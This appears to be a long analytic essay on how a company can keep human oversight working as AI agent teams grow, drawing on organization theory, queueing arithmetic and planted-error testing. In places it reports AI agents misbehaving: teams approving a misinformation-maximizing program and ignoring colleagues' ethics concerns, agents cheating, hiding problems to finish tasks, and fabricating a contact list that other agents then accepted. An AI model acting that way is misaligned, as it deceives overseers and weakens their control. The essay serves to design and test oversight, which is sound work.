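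Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *OrgAgent*, found a more favorable result for hierarchy. They arranged agents like a company, with one layer for planning, one for solving the problem and one for checking the final answer. This hierarchy beat a flat team in seven of nine combinations of model and question-answering benchmark, and used 46 to 79 percent fewer tokens. Hierarchy may have helped because these questions, unlike a business report, have short answers that a reviewer can check. But the hierarchy differed from the flat team in several ways, so the source of the gain is unclear. Both this study and the laptop experiment measured output quality, not human control.

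### Reviewers with separate information

Another way to improve review is to control what each reviewer knows. Waites built a system in which one agent writes a document from a set of sources, a second checks every claim against those sources, and a third judges the argument without seeing the sources, which it has no tool to open. A reviewer who knows that good evidence exists may not notice that the draft never presents it, and hiding the sources prevents this mistake.

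Over 474 tasks, the checking agent flagged 52 percent of the 733 documents it reviewed as containing at least one unsupported claim. In one case, the writing agent had to summarize the literature from search results that contained little more than titles. It first invented themes, which the checking agent rejected. After several rounds, the writing agent refused to make anything up and proposed four alternatives.

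A reviewer who tossed a coin would also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites takes as a sign of genuine quality control. Nobody independently measured how many of the flags were right. The study had no comparison team with shared information, and the scores that rose during revision came from the third agent itself. The design is promising, but these results can't show that separating the information caused the improvement. They also don't show that the design saved any human attention, because they measure document quality and a person directed the work throughout.

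### When approval between agents means little

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, came closer to studying control. They measured whether agents followed their developer's standards of behavior when breaking them would help the business. In ten tasks, agents acted as consultants to companies facing problems that had led real firms into trouble with regulators. In the other two, agents wrote software, such as a news recommendation system whose most popular articles were often false.

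Teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 did better for the business than a single agent with the same model, but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, the single agent's proposals scored 2.9 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Single agents refused more often, which explains some of the gap, but it was still 2.3 points with refusals excluded. Human raters who didn't know the source of each proposal also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

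The transcripts suggest why the agents failed to correct each other. Agents with narrow tasks, such as forecasting costs, treated ethics as outside their job. Consultants who raised concerns by email got no answer, and their colleagues left them off later emails. The coding agents needed a colleague's approval for each piece of work, but reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. One reviewer had written a fairly balanced ranking program, then approved a colleague's program that maximized misinformation.

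Better models may solve part of this problem. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consulting tasks and a hospital task, but remained as large as before in the news task. OpenAI's models showed no consistent gap. Shen and colleagues also tried adding simple forms of review, but these did not close the gap. No person supervised the teams, so the study shows that agents can fail to control one another, but not how often a human overseer would have caught the problem.

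### When agents should settle problems themselves

When agents settle a decision through lateral links, it never reaches a person, which reduces the overseer's load but also creates risk. An overseer who receives fewer exceptions can't tell from the count alone whether agents are solving problems well or merely agreeing with each other.

Links also let errors travel, as they did with cheating in Vaid's networks. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models this much like an infection. An error that has reached only a few agents will spread if:

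β × ρ > δ

Here β is the rate per round at which a mistaken agent misleads each agent linked to it, and δ is the rate at which a misled agent recovers. ρ depends on the pattern of links, and equals the number of links per agent if every agent has the same number. Suppose β is 2 percent and δ is 10 percent. If 20 agents all talk to one another, each has 19 links, so β × ρ is 38 percent, above δ, and the error spreads. If each has four links, β × ρ is 8 percent, below δ, and the error dies out.

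A central agent doesn't necessarily prevent this. In the experiments behind the model, errors quickly took over teams with a central hub and spread more slowly in decentralized ones. But Kim and colleagues found the lowest error growth in centralized teams. The results may differ because a lead agent can stop an error by checking what it receives, but will pass any error it accepts on to everyone.

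The software company should therefore let agents settle a type of problem themselves only if software, not the agents, records the request, the evidence, any objections and the outcome. Any unresolved objection should also go to an overseer automatically. In Shen and colleagues' consultancy, such a rule would have brought the ignored concerns to a person's attention.

Each type of settlement also needs one named overseer who decides what agents may settle and is accountable for the results. Otherwise, the coding overseer may assume that the testing overseer is watching, much as the agents in that study seemed to leave ethics to someone else. The overseer responsible for failing tests, for example, could let agents rewrite the code up to three times but forbid them to change the test.

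A reviewer should be independent of the agents that reached the settlement. It should run on a different model where possible, have its own access to the evidence and not share the other agents' target. It should have to cite a failed test or missing evidence when it sends work back, because the laptop reports got more cautious but no better when a manager relied on its own judgment.

The consequences must also be reversible. A failing test meets all of these conditions, because the agents can run it again, an earlier version of the code is saved and the overseer can read the record the next day. If invoicing and reporting agents agree to send a customer's data to another company, their decision fails the reversibility condition even if both have good reasons, because nobody can take the data back.

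With the supervisor agents described earlier, overseers would review six settlements an hour, or 240 in a 40-hour week. That many reviews is enough to tell an error rate of 2 percent from one of 8 percent, but not 3 percent from 5. Since the arrangement stops saving time when the error rate reaches about 4 percent, the company would need several weeks of reviews before it could safely let the agents settle more.

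## What the evidence says about reducing versus expanding

Much of the research on human organizations examines one strategy at a time, such as divisions (Armour and Teece), slack (Nohria and Gulati) or software (Bloom and colleagues). Galbraith argued more broadly that organizations perform badly when their capacity to process information doesn't match the amount they have to process. Several studies have tested that claim, but very few have compared reducing the load with expanding the capacity.

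### Does matching capacity to needs pay off?

In *Information Processing as an Integrating Concept in Organizational Design*, Tushman and Nadler (1978) make the general claim that performance depends on how well the capacity provided by an organization's structure matches the information needs created by its tasks. Too little capacity leads to late decisions or guesses, while too much leads people to spend time on unnecessary meetings and reports. Several structures may suit the same needs, so managers have a choice. The article is a review that proposes this approach and offers no new test of it.

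Two years earlier, Van De Ven, Delbecq and Koenig (1976), in *Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations*, studied how 197 work units in a government employment agency coordinated their work. Units with uncertain tasks relied less on rules and plans and more on direct conversation and meetings. Interdependent units used more coordination of most kinds, especially meetings. Larger units relied more on rules and plans. The study did not measure performance, so it does not show whether these ways of coordinating helped the units.

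Uncertain work led units to rely more on talking, and larger size led them to rely more on rules. The software company faces both pressures because it wants to double the number of agents without making their work more predictable.

Drazin and Van de Ven (1984) did measure performance in *An Examination of Alternative Forms of Fit in Contingency Theory*. They surveyed 629 work units in 60 employment offices in California and Wisconsin, took efficiency (output per full-time position) from office records, and tested three definitions of fit on the same data.

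| Definition of fit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: badly fitting units disappear, so those that remain must fit | Does structure vary with task uncertainty? | Yes. Units with uncertain tasks had fewer standard procedures, more expert staff and more communication |
| Interaction: each feature of structure helps only at the right level of uncertainty | 22 tests, covering 11 features and two measures of performance | One significant result |
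| Systems: the whole pattern of features has to suit the task | Does performance fall as a unit departs from the ideal pattern? | Yes. The correlation was −0.25 with efficiency and −0.14 with job satisfaction |

One significant result in 22 is what chance alone would be expected to produce. For the systems test, Drazin and Van de Ven averaged the scores of the most efficient units at each level of uncertainty and treated that profile as the ideal. They then calculated how far every other unit was from it:

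distance = √(sum over the 11 features of (ideal score − unit's score)²)

The most efficient units are close to the ideal by construction, which could have created the correlation. Drazin and Van de Ven repeated the test without them and got nearly the same result. But the effect is small. Distance from the ideal accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in efficiency and 2 percent in satisfaction. A correlation also can't rule out that efficient offices found it easier to organize themselves well.

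If patterns matter more than single features, adding a dashboard to an otherwise unsuitable arrangement may achieve little. *Returning to the Frontier of Contingency Theory of Organizational and Institutional Designs* (Van de Ven, Ganco and Hinings, 2013) cites similar results from John Child's studies of manufacturers and airlines. Successful firms kept their structures consistent, even when that meant a poorer match with their environment, while less successful firms tried to respond to every outside demand and ended up with inconsistent structures.

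The same review concludes that support for the theory is good for simple, stable jobs and organizations but limited for complex, changing ones. Companies that run AI agents usually face changing conditions. Most of the early studies also treated fit as something an organization either has or lacks, but needs can change within a single project. *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination* examined 13 circuit-board and aircraft-tubing operations and found that coordination methods typically changed as a product moved through development.

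Keller (1994), in *Technology Information-Processing Fit and the Performance of R-and-D Project Groups*, followed 98 research and development groups over time. He measured two features of their tasks: how often the work departed from routine, and how far it lacked known methods of solution. He then compared each with how much information the group processed:

misfit = |information need − information processing|

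Groups whose information processing suited the amount of nonroutine work received better quality ratings from management, both at the time and a year later. The later ratings make this stronger evidence than a single survey. But how well a group's information processing suited the lack of known methods for its work did not predict quality. Daft and Lengel (1986) suggest a possible reason: some problems are ambiguous rather than short of data. An overseer with two contradictory requirements needs someone to decide what the customer wants, because more logs won't resolve the contradiction.

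The formula also shows why studies of fit cannot establish whether reducing or expanding is better. If a group's need is 7 and its processing is 4, the misfit is 3, and either lowering the need to 4 or raising the processing to 7 removes it. The formula even implies that a group that processes too much information is no better off than one that processes too little, which is doubtful when the danger is a missed error.

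*Information Processing View of Organizations* (2005) used interviews and surveys to collect data on companies' purchasing of 142 products. Buyers' information needs fell into two groups and their capabilities into three, and the combination of needs and capabilities affected how well purchasing went. The employment offices showed no such interaction, so their result may not be general. However, the purchasing study was exploratory, and buying from suppliers is quite different from supervising a workforce.

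Burton, Lauridsen and Obel (2002), in *Return on Assets Loss from Situational and Contingency Misfits*, wrote if-then rules to define misfits and applied them to 224 small and medium-sized Danish firms. A misfit could be within a firm's situation (such as a strategy that doesn't suit its market) or between its situation and its structure. Firms with a misfit had a lower return on assets than firms with none. Contrary to what Burton and colleagues expected, firms with several misfits did no worse than firms with one.

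If that is right, a firm with three misfits might fix one or two of them and see no improvement. But return on assets depends on much besides organization, and a struggling firm may develop misfits because it is losing money. The rules also cover strategy and other matters that have little to do with overloaded managers.

### A simulation that treats exceptions as hidden work

A manager can use Galbraith's theory to see that overload is possible, but not to predict where or when it will occur. Levitt and Kunz (2002), in *Design Your Project Organization as Engineers Design Bridges*, describe the Virtual Design Team, a Stanford simulation that tries to predict both. It gives each worker or small team a queue of work and a limited capacity. Scheduled tasks enter the queue first. If two tasks depend on each other, the simulation adds messages for the people doing them. If a task fails, the simulation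 adds rework to the tasks that relied on it.

Exceptions occur at random when a simulated worker lacks the information to continue and asks a supervisor. The worker waits while the question is in the supervisor's queue. If the answer takes too long, the worker guesses, which Levitt and Kunz call "delegation by default", and the simulation raises the error rate in later work. Project plans normally include only the scheduled tasks and leave out what Levitt and Kunz call hidden work, which can exceed the planned work in a hurried project.

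An early test involved a mid-1990s Lockheed project to turn a military missile launcher into a commercial launch vehicle for satellites. The Navy had allowed five to seven years for each new version, but commercial customers wanted delivery in one year. Three months into the project, the Stanford group simulated two of the project's five teams. It predicted no trouble for the structures team, but it predicted that the avionics engineers who dealt with an outside supplier of cable harnesses would at times fall more than 50 working days behind. Lockheed had outsourced the harnesses to save money, but coordinating with the supplier would take about ten times the effort the in-house team had needed.

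The simulation predicted a resulting delay of about four months. It also suggested expanding the group from three engineers to five and assigning more skilled people. Lockheed's managers changed nothing, since the method was still experimental. The vehicle launched four months late, within days of the predicted date. It soon went out of control, and the safety officer had to destroy it. The company's analysis found that the most likely cause was a cable harness that ran too close to a heat source.

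Because nobody acted on the forecast, the project was a fair test of it. About a year before the launch, a model built on Galbraith's account of exceptions had identified the bottleneck and predicted the length of the delay. But the remedy was never tested, and a team of five engineers might also have been late. The simulation predicted that the harness engineers would miss many messages, but not that a cable would be misplaced. A missed message plausibly led to that mistake, though this is unproven.

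This was also only one project, which *Simulating Project Work Processes and Organizations* calls "initial evidence". *A Trajectory for Validating Computational Emulation Models of Organizations* (Thomsen, Levitt and colleagues, 1999) argues that validating such a model takes a sequence of different steps. By 2002, companies had used the method on more than 100 projects, but Levitt and Kunz do not report how often its forecasts were wrong. They also limit the method to familiar kinds of work with well-understood tasks, done by people whose goals broadly agree.

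### A chip project that tried both

Another of Levitt and Kunz's cases comes closer to comparing expansion with reduction. In 1998, a start-up needed a custom chip for its handheld organizer by the third week of May. The team's plan, which counted only scheduled work, had the chip ready by the end of May. In the simulation, the chip wasn't ready until mid-September, and the chief designer fell 18 working days behind because he had to answer questions and attend meetings on top of his own work.

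The team then tried out changes in the simulation.

| Plan | Predicted completion |
|---|---|
| Original plan | Mid-September |
| Three more full-time staff in the most overloaded positions | Early August |
| Also move three tasks to less busy people and hire more skilled engineers to verify the design | Mid-July |
| Keep the extra staff and outside engineers, and make the chip run more slowly | Third week of May |

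Adding and rearranging people saved about two months, after which the team saw no more feasible ways to save time by doing so. The team could not absorb more than three newcomers, since each one takes up colleagues' time at first. Letting junior staff decide more for themselves would have saved only a few days and made missed communication too likely. A slower chip that was still fast enough for the product saved roughly another two months because it was much simpler to lay out. In Galbraith's terms this was slack, because the company accepted lower performance.

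The team finished in the second week of May, which supports the combined plan but can't show how much each part contributed. The team also considered the slower chip last, so nobody knows how much simplification alone would have achieved. The case still gives the software company a good reason to ask what customers could do without before it hires more overseers. If weekly releases would satisfy them, for example, daily ones create exceptions for little benefit.

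### Simpler systems or better crews?

Accident researchers have long debated a starker version of this choice. Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Small faults in these systems can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the effects spread before anyone works out what is happening. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

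Perrow distrusted the usual remedies because backups and alarms add parts that can interact with all the others, and training cannot prepare people for a combination of faults that nobody has imagined. He also thought such plants were impossible to organize well, because unforeseen faults require local staff who are free to investigate, while fast-moving ones require central control and strict obedience. He therefore preferred to simplify systems and loosen the links between their parts, and to abandon the few systems whose worst accidents would be intolerable.

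*A Formal Model of Organizational Structure* (Malone, 1986) supports part of this argument mathematically. When a factory serves only one product division, its failure need not disrupt the other divisions. But the model leaves out day-to-day interaction between divisions, so it assumes the separation that a real company has to create.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organizations that seemed bound to have frequent accidents but had very few. In a 1987 article, they described US Navy aircraft carriers, where crews land jets on a short, moving deck although many of the sailors are new each year. The crews train constantly. Several people watch each landing and talk over separate channels, and even the most junior sailor on deck can stop flight operations. In 1991, La Porte and Paula Consolini described a similar practice in air traffic control, where colleagues gathered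 around a busy controller when traffic became heavy to watch for conflicts she might miss.

Perrow's side reasonably replies that these organizations may have been lucky or faced easier problems than they seemed to. Scott Sagan tested this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by examining the US nuclear weapons command, which also had strict training, many backups and a good public record. He found a long series of near-disasters, some of which the backups had made possible. For example, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, to confirm whether an attack had destroyed the radar. In 1968, a bomber on that duty crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the base and a bomb had gone off, the backup itself would have caused the signs of attack it was meant to check.

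La Porte and Rochlin replied in 1994 that they had never claimed accidents were impossible. They wanted to know how some organizations do so well for so long, which Perrow's theory can't explain. Near-disasters that people stop in time can also be evidence that an organization's methods work. Few countries would give up air travel because it is complex, so people need to know how to run it.

Nobody has compared similar aircraft carriers with more and less communication, a comparison that would settle the matter. Perrow started from accidents, and La Porte and his colleagues from successes.

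The successful organizations also reduce their load more than the debate suggests. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, keeps aircraft set distances apart, and holds planes on the ground when the airspace ahead is full. These measures correspond to self-contained units and slack, and leave controllers with few enough conflicts that a colleague's help makes a difference. Evidence from hospitals is another reason not to treat rules and conversation as substitutes. *Coordinating Mechanisms in Care Provider Groups* found that routines improved patient care by improving the interaction among staff, whereas organization-design theory had predicted that routines would replace it.

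The software company could copy the limits more easily than it could copy the crews. Three overseers with 120 agents don't have colleagues to spare, and an agent can complete an irreversible action before an overseer could call a colleague over.

### Can the theory be wrong?

No project could count against Galbraith's claim that needs and capacity always come into balance. If a project finishes on time, its capacity matched its needs, and if it finishes late, the delay counts as slack that made them match. Critics can raise the same complaint about Perrow's theory, since a complex plant that has never had an accident may just not have had one yet.

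The objection is right about the claim of balance, which is more a definition than a prediction. But the claim that mismatched organizations perform worse can be proved wrong if researchers measure needs, capacity and performance separately. Keller's study tested for a link between fit and quality and found none for one of its two task features. In the employment offices, nearly all the interaction tests failed. By contrast, the selection test did not measure performance, and Drazin and Van de Ven call fit in that approach an "unquestioned axiom". Malone compared his model with patterns researchers already knew about, a weaker test than the Stanford group's forecast of a date that had not yet arrived.

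The definition of oversight capacity already includes catching errors at an acceptable rate. So if the software company sees missed errors in April, it can't explain them by saying that its overseers were beyond their capacity.

The company can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring capacity first. Suppose it plants errors during March, varies how many exceptions each overseer receives, and finds that overseers catch at least 80 percent of the errors when they receive up to eight exceptions an hour. It can then predict that in April, overseers with more than eight an hour will miss more of a new set of planted errors than those with fewer. If overseers with twelve an hour do just as well, the prediction was wrong. The company may then decide that it had set capacity too low, but it needs another month of planted errors to test that.

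The measure of need also has to be independent of capacity, which is another reason to count exceptions per running hour rather than per clock hour.

### What carries over to AI agents

The evidence about limited attention carries over best to AI agents, because the overseers are still people and read no faster when an agent is asking the questions. The testers in Anthropic's trial, the operators at Milford Haven and the chief designer of the chip all had more to deal with than they could handle well.

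Evidence about how workers respond to a structure is much less certain to apply to AI agents. Galbraith's lateral links between departments work partly because people have careers to think about. A product manager with no formal authority can get help from other departments because the managers there want a good reputation and expect to need her help later. An agent that shuts down when its task ends has no such reason to cooperate, so whether it cooperates depends on its training and instructions.

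Morale also matters less among the agents, though the overseers' morale still matters. Job satisfaction was one of the two outcomes measured in the employment offices, and people may resent narrow jobs and constant monitoring. A company can give an agent one repetitive task and record everything it does without worrying that it will resign, so some forms of specialization and monitoring have fewer drawbacks than Galbraith expected.

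Losing independent errors is more serious, because the safety of an aircraft carrier depends on different people noticing different things. Suppose each checker misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, two checkers together miss 1 percent and three miss 0.1 percent. But if the checkers are copies of one model, and half of those misses come from cases that fool every copy, two checkers miss 5.3 percent and adding a third only lowers that to 5.0 percent.

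Agents' roles may also be less stable than people's. Xian and colleagues note that agents keep to their assigned roles only somewhat consistently over long exchanges, and that standard theories of organization design do not yet account for this. A liaison agent might start by passing on other groups' objections and later settle them itself. People also drift from their job descriptions, but usually over months rather than within a conversation.

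Unlike people, agents can be copied, so a company can run copies of the same agent through the same case under two different structures. Drazin and Van de Ven could not do that with employment offices, so research on agents could eventually provide better evidence about structure than research on people. But copying spreads an agent's flaws as easily as its skills, and agents' speed leaves less time to correct mistakes. In the launch-vehicle project, engineers who got no answer made their own decisions over a period of months, but an agent could do the same within minutes.

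Agents may also have different aims from their overseers, which would undermine the theory's main measurement. Galbraith assumed that workers refer the problems they can't solve. If an agent has learned to finish tasks no matter what, it may hide those problems, and a group whose need for oversight is dangerously high would then appear to need very little. Employees hide problems too, but the same training rarely causes thousands of them to start at once. The Stanford group later added conflicting goals to its simulation, but Levitt and Kunz still make no claims for projects where such conflicts are significant. The software company therefore can't rely on the number of escalations alone. It also has to plant cases that agents should escalate and count how many they do.

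The broadest argument for transfer from human organizations to AI agents comes from *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD. It argues that any group with a shared goal has to solve certain universal problems of organizing, whether its members are people or machines. An existing catalog describes multi-agent failures in 1,642 execution traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents did. According to the paper, these failures sort "almost perfectly" into the universal problems.

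This sorting helps an overseer diagnose failures. If one agent never passes on a fact that another needs, the overseer can recognize a problem of providing information and look up how companies have dealt with it. But the sorting is limited as evidence, because broad categories can fit almost any failure, just as Galbraith's four strategies can fit almost any response. A catalog of failures also can't show whether successful systems had the same weaknesses. And the traces record how agents failed at their tasks, not whether a person could have noticed and stopped them.

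Even a perfect diagnosis would not show that a remedy from human organizations works for agents. A company might deal with missing information by holding a weekly meeting, where people remember who said what and feel embarrassed if they ignored a warning. Agents in a meeting may instead fill their context windows with one another's messages and adopt the same mistake. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the same team structure improved results in financial analysis but worsened them in a planning game. The INSEAD paper acknowledges that the feasible solutions "remain to be discovered".

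To measure the effects of the remedies that organization theory recommends, researchers would have to choose one type of failure, apply the recommended remedy to half of the systems, and leave the rest unchanged. They would also have to record how many minutes of human attention each version required, because a remedy that prevents failures by sending every doubt to an overseer only shifts the work to that person.

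## Choosing a mix and testing that it works

Until researchers run such experiments, a company has to choose its mix from its own records. At 120 agents, the software company would have 60 exceptions an hour, which would take 300 minutes to review, but its three overseers have only 180 minutes between them. To keep utilization at or below 80 percent, the company could cut exceptions to 28.8 an hour, cut the average review to 2.4 minutes, or employ at least seven overseers. It could also combine smaller changes, and which combination works depends on why the exceptions arise.

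### Sorting exceptions by cause and stakes

The overseer who answers an exception can record its cause and whether the action would be easy to undo. The company could do this for a month and then scale the counts up to 120 agents.

| Cause | Exceptions an hour | Cheap to undo | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear or needlessly strict rule | 18 | 10 | Rewrite the rule or widen the tolerance |
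| Handoff between groups | 20 | 8 | Regroup the agents, then standardize what they pass on |
| Missing information | 12 | 5 | Give agents a searchable record of past decisions, and overseers the evidence with each request |
| Real novelty | 10 | 1 | Reserve an overseer's full attention |

Unclear rules are usually the easiest cause to fix, because one rewrite can end a series of identical questions. Agents also need to know the rules while they plan, or they will keep proposing actions that the software blocks. Besanson argues that when the queue is saturated, halving escalations in this way helps more than hiring. The queueing model only partly supports this. Halving the 60 exceptions and doubling the overseers to six both give 83 percent utilization, but exceptions wait 7 minutes with the first option and 3 with the second. The better argument for halving exceptions is that it avoids paying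 three more overseers.

For handoffs, Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes on a plain-text request that omits the departure airport and the cabin class. The booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the empty fields would have stopped the booking until the chatbot asked the contractor. A form can therefore create more questions, but they are asked before any money is spent and go to someone who knows the answer.

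A person should see any request that is irreversible, novel, external or low-confidence, as Reid and colleagues recommend, even if it arose from a badly written rule.

Tagging can go wrong when one early mistake produces several exceptions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a planning error that leads to four visible defects. The overseer should ask whether each exception would still have arisen if the earlier step had been right. Two overseers can also tag the same 50 cases independently. If they often disagree, the company should define the categories more clearly before it relies on the counts.

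### Estimating the effect at 120 agents

The company starts with slack. It lets the 24 cheap-to-undo actions go ahead each hour and reviews one in four later, which leaves 42 cases, or 30 percent fewer. Regrouping by product then removes three quarters of the 14 handoff cases among them, a further 25 percent. Better displays shorten the average review to 4.5 minutes:

60 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 4.5 = 142 minutes an hour

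That is 79 percent of the overseers' time. The remaining 38 minutes have to cover upkeep of the displays and routine checking, including checks across product groups.

This estimate assumes that slack removes handoffs and other exceptions in equal proportion. If slack removed almost only handoffs, regrouping would have little left to remove and utilization would be 101 percent. If slack removed no handoffs, utilization would be 67.5 percent. The company therefore needs to record cause and reversibility together.

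Each measure may also achieve less than planned. The table shows utilization when one measure falls short and the other two work.

| Measure that falls short | Half the planned effect | No effect |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | 95.6% | 112.5% |
| Regrouping | 91.9% | 105.0% |
| Better displays | 83.1% | 87.5% |

The plan is more sensitive to its two starting figures, the exception rate and the minutes per exception, than to any of the three measures. If either figure is a tenth higher than assumed, utilization rises by 8 points. Among the measures, the plan depends most on slack, and missing the slack target by a tenth adds 3 points.

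The minutes per exception are probably the least reliable figure in the plan. A short study can miss rare long repairs, and regrouping may slow reviews. If reviews take six minutes instead of 4.5, utilization is 105 percent, as high as if regrouping had achieved nothing.

The exception rate may not stay at 0.5 per agent either. If handoff exceptions grew in proportion to the number of pairs of agents, they would roughly quadruple, from 10 to 40 an hour. The total would then be 80 an hour instead of 60, and the same mix would give 87.5 percent.

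A fourth overseer would protect the company against most of these errors. Even if each overseer spends two minutes an hour with every colleague, the mix takes up 66 percent of four overseers' time. If slack also had no effect, utilization would be 94 percent, which is uncomfortably high, but the queue would not grow without limit.

### Comparing cost, delay and missed dangers

Choosing between the options requires more than comparing utilization. This comparison assumes that an overseer costs $200,000 a year and that 24 of the 2,400 exceptions in a 40-hour week are dangerous. A careful review catches 80 percent of dangerous actions, and a 2.4-minute review catches 50 percent. Under the mix, three of the 24 are mislabeled "cheap to undo", so they go ahead.

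| Option | Extra cost | Mean wait | Dangerous actions missed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack alone, with 69% of exceptions going ahead | Slower releases and more repairs | 5 minutes | 9 |
| Reviews of 2.4 minutes | None, if overseers simply hurry | 3 minutes | 12 |
| Nine overseers | $1.2 million a year | 1 minute | 5 |
| The mix, with three overseers | Regrouping, displays and some slower releases | 17 minutes | 7 |

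The hiring option needs nine overseers instead of seven because they spend time coordinating. The mix has the longest wait because each product group has its own queue. If the three overseers covered for one another, the wait would be about 4 minutes, though they would need time to keep up with each other's products.

With these assumptions, hiring is the safest option and the mix is a reasonable compromise. The company could spend up to $1.2 million a year on regrouping and displays before hiring became cheaper, but it would miss two more dangers a week than with hiring.

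The ranking depends on how well overseers review. If they catch only 14 percent of dangerous actions, as the testers in Anthropic's trial did, nine overseers and the mix would each miss about 21 a week. The extra salaries would then shorten waits but add almost no safety. The company should measure its overseers' catch rate before deciding whether to hire.

The company should also list what people will no longer see. Under the mix, 31.5 of the 60 hourly exceptions still reach a person. Another 18 go ahead with no review, and the company knows which ones they are. The last 10.5 are handoff exceptions that regrouping is supposed to prevent, but a lower count could also mean that agents have stopped reporting disagreements. The company can check by reading complete records of some finished changes in which no agent escalated anything.

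### Three deployments that need a different mix

Customer-service agents each handle their own conversations and hand over little work to each other, so regrouping them would achieve little. Suppose 120 such agents raise 60 exceptions an hour, 45 of which are requests to give a refund of up to $50. The company lets agents pay these refunds without asking and checks one in 20 later. This leaves 86 minutes of oversight work an hour, which two overseers can handle at 72 percent utilization. The company also needs a cap on total refunds, in case all the agents share a flaw.

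Infrastructure agents are at the other extreme. Reid and colleagues mention a trial at the Australian telecommunications company Telstra, in which agents detect an outage and move critical network applications to healthy hardware. If a bad change spreads through such a network in two minutes, a five-minute review can't stop it, however many overseers there are. People have to review the change before it starts, and ordinary software has to reverse it if the network's health declines.

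The company can control the load by limiting how fast the agents make changes. If it allows one change at a time and watches each for ten minutes, there are at most six an hour. An overseer who spends eight minutes on each is busy at most 80 percent of the time, however many agents are waiting. To go faster safely, the company has to split the network into regions that can't bring each other down, then give each region its own overseer. In an outage, waiting for approval can do more harm than acting, so agents also need a short list of rehearsed emergency actions they may take without it.

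Exploratory research agents raise few exceptions because there are few rules for them to break. They can work in an isolated environment where a failed experiment harms nobody, so giving them slack in their actions does almost no harm. But it also saves overseers little attention, since most of the load comes from judging results. If 120 agents each produce one report a day and an expert needs 40 minutes to judge each report, the judging takes 80 hours a day. Three overseers working eight-hour days at 80 percent utilization have about 19 hours for it.

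Here the company should run fewer lines of research and use the spare agents to test each result. With five agents per question, the company gets 24 reports a day, which keep the experts busy 67 percent of the time. The testing agents should start from the raw data, because agents easily accept claims that other agents made up. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file named after it. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents each spent more than eight hours looking for it, even though people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

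### How many planted errors a test needs

Planted errors show whether overseers still catch problems under the new arrangement. Natural errors are too rare to test this reliably. In Jarmak's example, a random sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the detection rate by 50 percentage points.

To tell a catch rate of 50 percent from one of 80 percent, the company needs 23 planted errors and a pass mark of 16. If p is the overseers' true catch rate, then:

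chance of passing = sum over k from 16 to 23 of [23! / (k! × (23 − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(23 − k)

Overseers who catch 50 percent of planted errors pass 5 percent of the time, and those who catch 80 percent pass 93 percent of the time. If the test had ten planted errors and a pass mark of seven, those who catch 50 percent would pass 17 percent of the time.

This tests one group against a fixed standard. Comparing two arrangements, such as the old display and the new one, takes more errors because chance affects both results:

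errors per arrangement = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The formula is approximate for small samples, so 40 each is safer. Telling 70 percent from 80 would take about 290 each, so a monthly test can reveal a collapse in review but not a slow decline.

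Eighty planted errors a month would take the overseers about six hours to review and would make up less than 2 percent of what they see. The planted errors should resemble real cases and arrive at both busy and quiet times.

Reid and colleagues suggest comparing what overseers catch under normal load with what reviewers find when they have enough time. The comparison also shows which kind of remedy the company needs. If overseers catch 80 percent of planted errors with enough time and 50 percent in a busy hour, the load is the problem. If they catch 50 percent in both, sending them fewer exceptions won't help, and the company should look at their training or the evidence they receive.

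Overseers may also catch errors in individual requests but lose track of the work as a whole. To test for this, Reid and colleagues propose asking them to reconstruct a finished job, including where someone could have intervened, and measuring how accurately and quickly they do it.

The company should also test that a refusal stops the action. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which the software records the refusal but the agent can still go ahead. The overseers should refuse some planted requests in a copy of the live system, and an engineer should then check that nothing changed there.

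### Load limits and when to pause agents

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum review load for each reviewer, set by risk level and time period. When the load exceeds this limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Deciding this in advance is meant to protect the quality of review.

The limit on how many exceptions each overseer handles should come from the planted-error tests, not from the time available. If the limit is eight an hour, as in the earlier March example, three overseers can handle 24 an hour and four can handle 32. The mix produces 31.5 an hour, so it needs four overseers, even though three have enough time.

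The company could start with these warning levels and adjust them after the first tests.

| Measure | Warning level | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions per overseer | More than eight an hour | Pause low-priority agents |
| Queue age | An exception has used up half its undo window | Answer it next and hold back new work |
| Viewing time | Less than a quarter of the time needed to read the request | A second overseer repeats a sample of those reviews |
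| Override rate (share of requests that overseers refuse or change) | Falls as the queue grows | Lower the load limit for busy hours |
| Planted errors caught | Fewer than 16 of 23 | Return to the last arrangement that passed |

The override rate is most useful for comparing busy and quiet hours with a similar mix of requests, because a low rate alone proves little.

The software can calculate how many agents to pause. With all 120 running, overseers receive about 0.26 exceptions per agent per hour under this mix. If a new model raises that rate by half, to 0.39, four overseers can support only 81 agents, so the software should pause 39. It has to pause a few more if there is already a backlog.

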